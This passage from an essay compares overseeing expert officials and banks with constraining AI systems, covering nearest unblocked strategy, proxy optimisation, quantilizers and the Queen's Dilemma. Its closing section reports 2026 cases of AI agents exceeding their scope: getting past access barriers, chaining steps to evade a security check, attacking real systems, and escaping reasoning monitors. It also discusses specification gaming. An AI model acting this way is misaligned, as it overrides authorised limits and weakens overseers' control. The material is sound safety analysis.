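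The committee still has to tell the 50 from the 495, which may take a judge or an expert, and it never sees the other 50 wrong decisions. Complaints are especially unreliable when victims do not know they were harmed. Patients and their families may complain loudly if a regulator approves a harmful drug, but patients who die because it rejected a lifesaving one usually never learn that the drug would have helped. If the regulator hears only complaints about harmful approvals, it has a reason to be too cautious.

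Oversight by complaint therefore relies on more than constraint, because the legislature also uses the knowledge of people who have seen an agency's decisions first-hand and who often employ specialists as good as the agency's own. Public comments on proposed rules supply the same kind of knowledge.

### The capability needed to write limits

Legislators can also limit officials directly by writing detailed laws, but that takes work. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan examined which legislatures do it. They compared the length of laws on the same subject, assuming that a longer law usually settles more details and leaves officials less freedom.

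Huber and Shipan's evidence from the United States covers state laws of the mid-1990s on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. A legislature at odds with the governor has more reason to write detailed limits on what state agencies can do, because the governor has influence over those agencies. Huber and Shipan found that such conflict led to longer laws mainly where the legislature had the capacity to write them, which they measured by how well the state paid its legislators. They also compared labour laws in parliamentary democracies and found shorter laws where cabinets changed often, which they took as a sign of low capacity.

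The length of a law is a poor measure of how tightly it constrains officials, because a forty-page law may give them twenty new powers while a one-sentence law may ban a practice outright. States that pay their legislators well also differ from other states in size, wealth and much else. But Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower found a similar pattern in 2016 by counting executive orders instead of words in laws. When the other party controlled Congress, US presidents issued fewer executive orders in periods when Congress had more resources.

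If these findings are right, setting limits takes capability, though a different kind from the subsystem's. Legislators with good staff and enough time can write a detailed health law without medical training, and a hospital's board can set rules on who may operate by consulting the medical staff. A legislature without time or staff can't write detailed limits itself, so it has to leave officials free or copy rules that somebody else wrote, perhaps the officials themselves.

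### What it costs to limit an official

Governments have to pay to enforce the rules they write. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues measured part of this cost in Punjab, Pakistan. Procurement officers there buy goods such as paper and printer toner for public offices. Before the province pays a bill, monitors in the accountant general's office check the officer's paperwork and can delay or refuse payment.

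The researchers randomly divided 600 procurement officers in 26 districts into four groups. One group received more autonomy through cash for small purchases that needed no advance approval and a fixed list of the documents that monitors could demand. A second group could earn bonuses for good value, a third received both changes, and the fourth carried on as before. The researchers recorded the features of each purchase so that they could compare prices for similar goods.

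Autonomy by itself reduced prices by 9 per cent without reducing quality. The effect was strongest under monitors who tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall but worked under monitors who approved purchases promptly.

Here the monitors enforcing the limits were part of the problem, and taking power away from the worst of them saved money even though the procurement officers had aims of their own. A monitor who can hold up a payment has power over the officer and the supplier, and may use it carelessly or for personal gain. A government usually relies on other officials to enforce its limits, and those officials need supervision too, which the argument for constraint overlooks when it treats the controlling layer as one body with one aim.

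Officers in the experiment still had to follow procurement law, and auditors could still examine their purchases afterwards. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy together with rigorous audits after the purchase. Such audits are fairly easy for printer toner, because many offices buy it and the price is on the invoice, but they would be harder for surgery or bridge design. The summary also warns that more autonomy could in time attract dishonest people to the job, which an experiment with existing officers could not measure.

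Evidence from Nigeria covers more complicated work. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combines independent engineers' assessments of progress on 4,700 public projects with a survey of management in the 63 civil service organisations responsible. Many projects had failed completely, and 38 per cent had never started.

An increase of one standard deviation in officials' autonomy was associated with completion rates 18 per cent higher. That increase is roughly the difference between an average organisation and one with more autonomy than five in six. The same increase in practices related to incentives and monitoring was associated with completion rates 14 per cent lower. In *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams used progress reports on 3,600 projects in Ghana and found associations in the same directions.

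These are correlations, so monitoring may not have caused the failures. A ministry whose projects keep failing may start to watch its staff more closely, and one with able staff may trust them more. Rasul and Rogger's measure also combines monitoring with incentives, so it does not isolate the effect of limits. But the experiment in Pakistan assigned autonomy at random, so the officers' ability could not have caused it. This makes it more plausible that autonomy itself does some good.

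In a later version of the Ghanaian study, published in 2021, the negative association between monitoring and task completion was weaker for tasks that officials could define clearly in advance. The positive association between autonomy and completion was stronger when it was clear afterwards whether officials had completed the task. A ministry that cannot specify beforehand how a new irrigation scheme should proceed may therefore do best to give its engineers autonomy and then check whether water reaches the fields.

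### Choosing whom to inspect

Inspectors who can choose which factories to visit may spare those that pay bribes. An obvious remedy is to choose the factories at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this remedy in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), working with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of about 960 industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random.

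Compliance at those plants rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues then modeled how the regulator chooses plants to visit, using the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In this model, half of all plants receive less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

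The factor of three comes from the model, so it depends on how well the model describes the regulator and the plants. The experiment itself supports a more modest conclusion, that extra random inspections achieved little. Random assignment protects against favouritism but discards what inspectors know. In Gujarat that knowledge was poor but still valuable, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring of pollution would reduce emissions further.

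The same four researchers had found in a 2013 study that removing a choice can also help. Many plants in Gujarat had to submit reports from private auditors, whom they chose and paid. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their emissions.

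Whether a limit on experts helps depends largely on what they were using their freedom for. In Gujarat, losing the choice of auditor hurt only plants that wanted a lenient one, whereas inspectors mostly used their freedom to find heavy polluters. The government could learn how that freedom was used because someone could repeat the measurements at the chimney. The audit reform also changed how auditors were paid, so its success was not due to constraint alone.

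### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank regulators limit how much of its lending a bank can fund with borrowed money, but they often have to rely on the bank's own measurements. If a bank lends €92 million from depositors and €8 million from its owners, it can lose €8 million before depositors are at risk. The owners' share is the bank's *capital*. Owners usually prefer to put in less capital because they then earn more profit per euro in good years, while other people bear part of the loss in a crisis.

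Under the older international rules, banks had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of most loans to companies, regardless of risk. That gave banks a reason to make risky loans, which earn more interest. The second set of rules from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, therefore tied capital to risk. IMFS's *Visiting Scholar Vikrant Vig about Banking Regulation and the Size of Banks* explains how Germany introduced these rules in 2007. Banks could keep a standard method or calculate their capital from their own estimates of risk, and the supervisor certified the models behind those estimates one loan portfolio at a time.

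A bank's estimates of default risk greatly affect how much capital it must hold. Suppose a bank lends €100 million to companies that each have a 1 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. With the usual assumptions about losses and the length of the loans, the Basel formula requires about €7.4 million of capital. If the bank reports a 0.5 per cent chance instead, the requirement falls to about €5.6 million, a quarter less. A supervisor would need years of data to see that the estimate was wrong, because a portfolio of 200 such loans would average only one more default a year than the bank's estimate implied.

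Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, studied what German banks did with this freedom. Because certification proceeded one portfolio at a time, a single bank often had some loans under the new method and others still under the old one, so the researchers could compare loans within the same bank. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain, and that large banks benefited at the expense of small ones.

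An earlier version of the paper, *The limits of model-based regulation*, reports that the default estimates banks gave the supervisor were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based method had higher default and loss rates than other loans but lower official risk weights.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans in question, which suggests that their loan officers recognised the risk that their models understated. The banks had little data on defaults, but honest error would not explain why those with more to gain underreported more. In 2014, Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche found a related pattern across more than a hundred banks in richer countries. Reported risk fell once supervisors approved a bank's models, particularly at banks short of capital.

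The German supervisor could enforce the capital requirement perfectly and the bank could still hold too little capital, because the requirement depended on a number the bank supplied. A speed limiter would have the same problem if it relied on the driving software it limits to measure the clear distance ahead. Certifying the bank's model did not solve the problem, because judging the model takes much of the expertise that the supervisor was trying to do without.

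### Simple and complex capital rules

Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England argued in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) for rules that depend less on banks' models. The title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee without solving any equations of motion, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. The first Basel agreement had 30 pages and the third had more than 600. Haldane and Madouros argued that such detail can make regulation worse, because banks and supervisors have to estimate thousands of quantities from a short history that includes few crises.

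Their preferred alternative is the *leverage ratio*, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets, regardless of their risk. They compared about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006, just before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio was better than the ratio based on risk weights at separating the banks that later failed from those that survived. According to the Investment Office summary of the speech, they suggested more scepticism towards banks' internal models and an equal role for the leverage ratio. The New Statesman (2013) reports that Haldane also argued later that complex rules favour whoever has the most resources to look for gaps in them. The German evidence that large banks gained at the expense of small ones fits this argument. Behn and colleagues also called for simpler and more transparent rules in a brief for the Cato Institute.

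A test on 100 banks before a single crisis cannot settle the matter. The leverage ratio was also not the main limit on most of those banks, so they had less reason to manipulate it. Firms can still manipulate it. In 2008, shortly before it collapsed, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used temporary sales to remove about $50 billion of assets from its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, which made its leverage look lower.

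Lenders with safe assets object that the simple leverage rule treats them unfairly. Suppose one rule requires capital of 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets and the leverage rule requires 3 per cent of all assets. A lender with €10 billion of mortgages and an average risk weight of 15 per cent needs €120 million under the first rule and €300 million under the second. The leverage rule is stricter whenever the average risk weight is below 37.5 per cent (3 divided by 8). In that range, the lender can switch to riskier loans without needing more capital.

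*Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report*, the Building Societies Association's response to a British review, accepted the leverage ratio as a cross-check on risk-weighted capital but warned that a high minimum would become the main requirement for firms with low-risk assets. Building societies mostly lend on homes, so they had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is correct. The leverage rule binds both safe banks and banks whose models wrongly present them as safe, so a regulator that cannot tell them apart has to accept some burden on the safe ones.

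In research for the European Central Bank, Michael Grill, Jan Hannes Lang and Jonathan Smith found that European banks close to the leverage limit took somewhat more risk after regulators announced it, but also added enough capital to outweigh the extra risk. In November 2025, US regulators loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banks because it was discouraging them from low-risk business such as trading government bonds. The regulators wanted the requirement to serve as a backstop to the risk-based rules.

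The present international rules combine the two approaches. They keep the banks' models but add the leverage ratio and a floor. The floor stops a bank from using its models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. A supervisor can apply the floor without understanding the models. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by underreporting risk, but until the bank reaches that limit, it has the same reason to underreport. These rules require a bank to have enough capital to survive some of its mistakes, but they do not make it lend to good businesses.

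### Working to rule

Bankers who exploit a rule usually want more profit than the regulator intended, whereas employees who *work to rule* use obedience to put pressure on their employer. They do no more than their contracts require and follow every procedure, including slow ones that managers normally let them skip. This slows work down, but the employer can hardly discipline people for obeying its own instructions, and the employees, unlike strikers, do not lose pay.

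In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers with a grievance would bring the city's traffic to a halt by all suddenly following the traffic code exactly. He also describes a long dispute in the 1990s at Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, in which workers gave up the quicker methods they had devised and went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing that this would slow production and lower quality.

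Caterpillar had presumably judged all those procedures acceptable, and its workers were now obeying them more faithfully than before. The company lost only the workers' willingness to use their own judgement on its behalf. In Scott's view, formal rules depend on informal practices that the rules do not describe and could not create. A manager who sees good results under a set of rules may therefore credit the rules for results that depend on the employees' goodwill.

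In a 2008 study, the economist Alexandre Mas followed Caterpillar machines into the second-hand market and found that those built at factories during a labor dispute received worse appraisals and lower prices. Working to rule was only part of the cause, because the dispute also included strikes and temporary replacement workers. His 2006 study of New Jersey police comes closer to isolating the effect of goodwill. When police unions and their employers disagreed about pay, an arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. In the months after the police lost, arrest rates fell and reported crime rose compared with places where they had won, although the law and the officers' powers were the same in both cases.

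More rules would not have solved the problem. Mas's police could have met an arrest quota by picking up people for trivial offences, and a longer manual would have given Caterpillar's workers more procedures to follow slowly. Employers usually end a work-to-rule by negotiating, which changes what employees want to do within the rules.

### How officials differ from AI systems

The record of governments is evidence that less expert people can control more expert ones, but officials and their overseers share much that does not come from the limits placed on officials, including being subject to the same courts. An official who takes a bribe can go to prison, and most officials would dread prison even if their minister never threatened them with it. An AI system cannot go to prison, and nobody knows whether its developers could give it anything comparable to lose.

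Employers also choose officials partly for their conduct in earlier, less important posts, and the hope of promotion or a pension gives officials reason to behave well for decades. Promotions and pensions are rewards rather than constraints, but they already existed wherever the field studies took place. In Punjab, greater autonomy lowered prices among officers who had jobs to keep and expected audits, so the result does not show that an AI system with the same freedom would also save money.

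Social norms matter for similar reasons. Engineers and accountants learn in training what their profession considers disgraceful, and their colleagues may refuse to join in wrongdoing or may report it. A minister can also guess roughly what tempts an official, because similar things tempt the minister. Language models learn from human writing and can describe these norms in detail, but that does not mean they will follow them.

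Oversight by complaint depends on how capable the outsiders are. A chemical company can challenge an environmental agency because the company employs its own chemists. If an AI system surpassed everyone affected by its decisions, people might still notice that they had lost money, but not that a better decision had been possible. Other AI systems could examine its work for them, but the overseer would then need a reason to trust those systems. Rost makes a similar point about central banks, whose capabilities are not far beyond those of the legislatures that oversee them.

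AI systems also differ from officials in how alike they are and how fast they act. The 600 officers in Punjab were different people, and a trick one of them discovered would have spread slowly. Copies of one AI model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a loophole that one copy finds may be available to all of them at once. Public comment on a proposed rule takes months, and an AI system making thousands of decisions an hour would have acted long before the comments arrived.

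Regulated banks may be a closer comparison than officials. They employ specialists the regulator cannot match, have a strong incentive to find the cheapest way to comply, and supply many of the measurements that their limits depend on. But bankers can still go to prison, and banks need the trust of customers and other banks.

The overseer of an AI system has some advantages over a ministry overseeing an official. A developer can give a model the same case twice and erase its memory in between, which a ministry cannot do with an official. Before letting an AI system buy anything, an overseer could put it through 10,000 simulated purchases, some with a bribe on offer, and see how often it accepted. The results would be informative only if the system could not tell the simulated purchases from real ones.

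## Options that the rule-maker did not foresee

The acceptability premise is that every permitted option is tolerable, but a rule-maker can assess only the options they know about, and a subsystem that is better at search will find others. In the delegation model, a surgeon exploits the manager's limited awareness by not mentioning moderate machines. A subsystem can also end up in a gap in the rules that neither it nor the manager knew about when the manager wrote them. Simulation has the same weakness as limits, since even ten thousand simulated purchases don't test an option that nobody thought to include.

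### The nearest option still allowed

Suppose a hospital uses a scheduling program to shorten its official average wait for surgery, which is 90 days. The program first proposes removing patients from the waiting list if they miss a phone call, which would cut the average to 40 days. The manager forbids this. The program then proposes ordering extra scans that restart patients' official waiting time, which would cut the average to 42 days. Opening an operating theatre on Saturdays would get patients treated sooner, but it would cut the official average only to 70 days. The program will not propose it until the manager has forbidden every trick that would bring the average below 70 days.

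The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. The main example in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is an AI system with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it plans to use cocaine instead. As they block each new plan, it moves on to a new drug that is on nobody's list, then to paying people to administer heroin, and then to advertising heroin. After each correction the system seems well behaved until it becomes more capable again and finds more options.

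When a rule bans a harmful behaviour, the system may replace it with one that is just as harmful. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the system's goal. The ban leaves that goal in place, and similar behaviour is likely to score nearly as well.

Arbital gives three conditions for expecting the problem. The system must search for whatever meets its criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant alternatives, and people must lack an exact definition of what they value in it. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses doesn't create the problem, because anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none is equivalent. Chess is much richer, but its rules define winning exactly, so nobody has to keep correcting a chess program's goal. Medicine and business usually meet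 all three conditions. People and firms also look for the nearest legal substitute when a law blocks something profitable, as banks did with rules on risk.

In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano agrees that such corrections are hopeless, but he thinks developers should instead avoid building systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. He expects most reasonable developers to do so. Yudkowsky replies that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich space even if their designers meant them to act on people's approval. The behaviour of the automated researchers that gamed their scores is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since they were language models without a hand-written goal inside them.

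### How a wider search finds gaps

The same limits can be adequate for a weak searcher and inadequate for a strong one. Suppose one permitted option in 1,000 is harmful and the subsystem draws options independently at random. The chance that n draws include at least one harmful option is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5 per cent for 100 draws, about 50 per cent for 693 and 99.3 per cent for 5,000.

Independence means the result of one draw gives no information about the next. Real searches often produce many versions of a few ideas. If 5,000 proposals are 50 ideas in 100 near-identical versions each, the chance of a harmful one is only about 4.9 per cent. On the other hand, a subsystem that looks for gaps could find one much sooner.

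A subsystem may also find a harmful option without choosing it. If harm is unrelated to the subsystem's score, the best-scoring of 5,000 options is harmful one time in 1,000, the same as for a single draw. If every harmful option outscores every harmless one, the chance is 99.3 per cent. A wide search is therefore most dangerous when the same features make an option harmful and raise its score. This happens easily when the score leaves out a kind of harm, because an option that causes that harm can then score higher than one that avoids it.

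AI developers meet this problem when they use best-of-N, a method that generates several answers to a question and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a remedy called pessimism, which lowers the scores of answers that the scoring model rates less reliably. It proves that pessimism improves on plain best-of-N in a simplified model, which is meant to aid intuition rather than describe language models realistically.

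### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about a robot that maximises a *proxy*, a goal that includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. In their model, resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer wants a high total across four equally weighted attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four attributes' values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table follows the system from a starting point chosen for easy arithmetic, and no attribute can fall below zero.

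| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system helps at first, because revenue and engagement were low. Later it loses more than it gains, and the last step raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers the total by 1.86. A weaker optimiser that got stuck partway would have served the designer better than one that finished optimising.

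The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The theorem concerns attributes that can fall further. For any level of total value, however low, it shows that fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the total down to that level or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. It requires that people always prefer more of each attribute, that more of each always uses up resources, and that the proxy stays fixed and rises with every attribute it mentions. It also requires that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given value must be compact, whatever that value is.)

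Diminishing returns are enough to meet this last requirement if total value and total resource use are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and if every unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. The theorem does not establish how soon the loss comes, and a system that stops early may never reach it, so the theorem is best read as a warning about very strong optimisation. It also does not cover attributes that improve together without using more resources.

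The theorem is about goals, but the same model also shows what limits can add. Suppose the designer forbids the system to let diversity fall below 5, but sets no limit on well-being because nobody thought of it. The system ends with revenue and engagement at about 6.12 each, diversity at 5 and well-being at 0, for a total of about 17.2. That total is about 3 points higher than it would be without the limit on diversity, but the limit does not protect well-being.

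### Why rules stay incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that even a careful rule-maker usually cannot finish the list, and compares an AI system's goal to a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long held that people can rarely write one, because they cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties also prefer to wait and renegotiate when they know more.

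Even a simple contract has gaps. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Courts and custom supply the missing terms, so the buyer does not have to pay for rotten peas. An AI system has no such terms unless it has learned them and acts on them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It got a high score by circling the same targets and never finished the race, which anyone who knew what a race is would have seen as a failure.

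They therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps as people do, by working out what law and culture would imply. That would help with the acceptability premise, but it goes well beyond constraint, because it gives the subsystem an understanding of what the rule-maker meant and a reason to act on it. Courts also usually fill gaps after something has gone wrong. That is less useful after a fatal operation than after a sale of rotten peas, where the seller can return the money.

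The paper acknowledges a limit to the comparison with contracts. A supplier has its own interests before signing a contract, while an AI system in principle gets its goal from the designer. But a similar conflict can arise when the stated goal differs from the one the designer intended. A system that expected people to rewrite its goal might withhold information to keep its current one.

### Listing what the subsystem may do

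Arbital recommends that developers list what an AI system may do instead of what it may not. Suppose the system becomes more capable and can consider 10,000 new options, of which 10 are harmful and 200 are better than anything it could do before. A list of forbidden options written before the improvement would allow all 10,000, including the harmful ones. A list of permitted options would block the harmful ones, but it would also block the 200 that would have made the improvement worthwhile.

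To recover the 200, somebody has to tell the good new options from the bad. The list therefore only gives the rule-maker time to learn which options are good. If the rule-maker never learns this, the system remains about as useful as it was when they wrote the list.

A list of permitted actions can also allow much more than it appears to. An entry such as "email a supplier" lets the system order gloves, but it also lets the system propose a price-fixing agreement. Entries also combine, as the drugs on the hospital's list did. Twenty permitted actions, taken in any order over ten steps, make about 10 trillion sequences. Nobody can assess each one, so the rule-maker needs a rule about sequences, and writing that rule requires some idea of how harm could build up.

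### Penalties for large side effects

Another proposal is to penalise a system for changing the world too much, whatever the change is. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested in 2017 comparing the likely states of the world with those expected if the AI system had never existed, and heavily penalising any large difference. Other researchers have tried to learn a suitable penalty from demonstrations. A hard cap on the measured change would count as constraint alone, but a penalty inside the system's goal does not, because it changes the system's aims.

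In the ideal version, the system leaves every attribute that its goal omits exactly as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain. In the table, however, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of resources, so revenue and engagement cannot rise above 1 each. The system avoids harm by changing nothing, and the total stays at 16 when 20 is possible.

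The designer can do better by changing the proxy over time. At the start, an extra unit of resources adds the most value when spent on revenue and the least when spent on diversity. If the system may trade only these two against each other and the others stay fixed, both settle at 5 and the total rises to 18. Trading engagement against well-being in the same way then raises the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, repeating such steps leads to the best possible state. But at each step the designer must know which attributes currently matter most and least, including those that are hard to measure, and must still be able to change the goal.

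A real penalty also needs a way to measure change. Curing a common disease changes millions of lives, while deleting one allergy record is a tiny change that may kill a patient. A penalty that weighted all changes equally would rule out the cure and allow the deletion. The measure therefore has to reflect which changes matter, and that requires much of the understanding that the penalty was supposed to replace.

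### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilizers* in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions experienced staff would take. It ranks these actions by a score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the staff, and as q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action the staff would ever take.

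Keeping only the best fraction q of actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If an action's hidden harm is never negative and averages k under the trusted distribution, it therefore averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Suppose that one staff decision in 10,000 causes a disaster with a harm of 1 and the rest cause no harm, so k = 0.0001. If q = 0.01, the limit is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. If the disastrous decisions all score in the top 1 per cent, the quantilizer makes one of them one time in 100. A maximiser would make one every time if a disastrous decision had the highest score.

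The bound holds for any ranking, even one meant to cause harm, so it is especially suited to a less capable controlling layer. The layer could collect 1,000 proposals from people it trusts, have a far more capable system select ten, and choose one of the ten at random. If the average harm per proposal is 0.0001, the total harm across all 1,000 is 0.1 on average. Even if the system selected the ten worst, the average harm from the final choice would be at most 0.1/10, or 0.01. The layer does not have to understand any proposal, but it needs a trustworthy source of proposals and must stop the system from adding or altering any.

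The quantilizer's safety requires giving up rare, excellent actions. If the staff would choose a brilliant treatment only once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000. Measured as for the courier's doors, the quantilizer adds at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of direction to what the staff provide, although a much more capable system could have added far more.

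MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilizers behave poorly when they face the same kind of decision repeatedly. In the example, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions is about 1 per cent for the staff and 63 per cent for the quantilizer. The paper also notes that a quantilizer's safety depends on the trusted distribution. A quantilizer rarely hands its task over to a maximiser if people would rarely do so, but it also copies any dangerous habits people have.

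*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on hidden gains. Suppose half of the staff's actions have a hidden value of +100 and the other half −100, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores better, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half, and the average hidden value falls to −100. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

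Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a program had to make a one-legged robot hop forward but received points for leaning forward. In every task, a program trained to maximise the flawed score exploited it and did worse than the quantilizers. The strictest quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task to which the theory's guarantee applies.

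*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) likewise finds that a quantilizing agent may give up much of the observed reward but often obtains more of the true reward. The agent's guarantee becomes much weaker when it must spend most of its time moving between good states. A reply in the comments on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

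### The Queen's Dilemma

Rules can also fail to protect the rule-maker's own influence. The mathematician Daniel Murfet illustrates this with a thought experiment he calls the Queen's Dilemma. In a game of chess, one AI plays White, while a person and a second AI play Black together. The person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI partner makes all the other moves and may also move the queen. If the person tells the partner to put winning above everything else, the partner may arrange its pieces so that the queen can hardly move, because the person's moves are usually worse than its own.

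The partner never breaks a rule or takes away the person's turn. The person can still make any legal move with the queen, but few are left and none matters much. A hospital manager could be in the same position if a program scheduled purchases so that vetoing any of them would close a ward.

One reader objected that the dilemma depends on leaving something out of the goal. The person evidently wants some say in the game as well as a win. Either a perfectly aligned partner would accept a lower chance of winning to give the person that say, or "winning" already includes the value of having a say and there is nothing to regret. The objection seems right, but it makes the person's influence another omitted attribute of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, and one that is hard to measure.

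The same reader pointed out that the person could bargain by threatening to play badly. The partner would then have to share control or immobilise the queen completely, and playing without a queen is a serious disadvantage against a strong opponent. The threat is credible early in the game but weakens with each square the queen loses. The person therefore has to notice in time what the partner is doing, which takes some skill at chess.

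Another reader questioned whether people should want to keep control forever once they have good reason to think that AI systems share their values. That question is about what people should aim for, so it does not affect the dilemma's point that a list of legal moves cannot guarantee that a player's moves will continue to matter.

### AI agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In 2026, developers reported several cases of AI agents going beyond what people had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. Researchers told it to share its results on a test only within the company, but the test's instructions were to publish them. The model found a way past the barriers meant to keep it from reaching outside systems and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they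 reached those barriers. In another case, the model got around a security check through steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity.

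Anthropic later assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open. The table separates what failed in three of these incidents and in OpenAI's publication case.

| Incident | The rule | Its enforcement | The model's aims and reasoning |
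|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model published its results | Two instructions conflicted | The barriers had a flaw | It kept trying where earlier models gave up |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | The prompt did not say which systems were in scope | The connection was open by mistake | It knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
| An Anthropic research model broke into outside accounts | As above | As above | It misread evidence that the systems were real, but stopped when it realised the truth |
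| Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software publicly | As above | As above | It continued despite strong evidence that the harm could be real |

Better enforcement would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, which believes that none would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Better rules would have helped with some models. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given stronger evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

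Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now also blames the models' recklessness and their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or tried to hide what they did. They kept working towards the assigned goal without giving enough weight to harm outside it. These are mostly the developers' own accounts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently.

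The first three of these incidents came from six of about 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. A few hundred trial runs would probably have missed behaviour that rare. But the rate may be much higher among runs that actually had an open connection, because the 141,000 include every run that Anthropic thought could have had one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state what is in and out of scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording described the environment, so when that description turned out to be false, the model had no rule to follow. The post also asks testers to check that each exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task as intended often look for other ways to complete it. It mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute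 in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it access, so a sealed environment would not have been an option.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the behaviour. Monitors that can block an action before it takes effect reliably caught it. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the behaviour as harming nobody.
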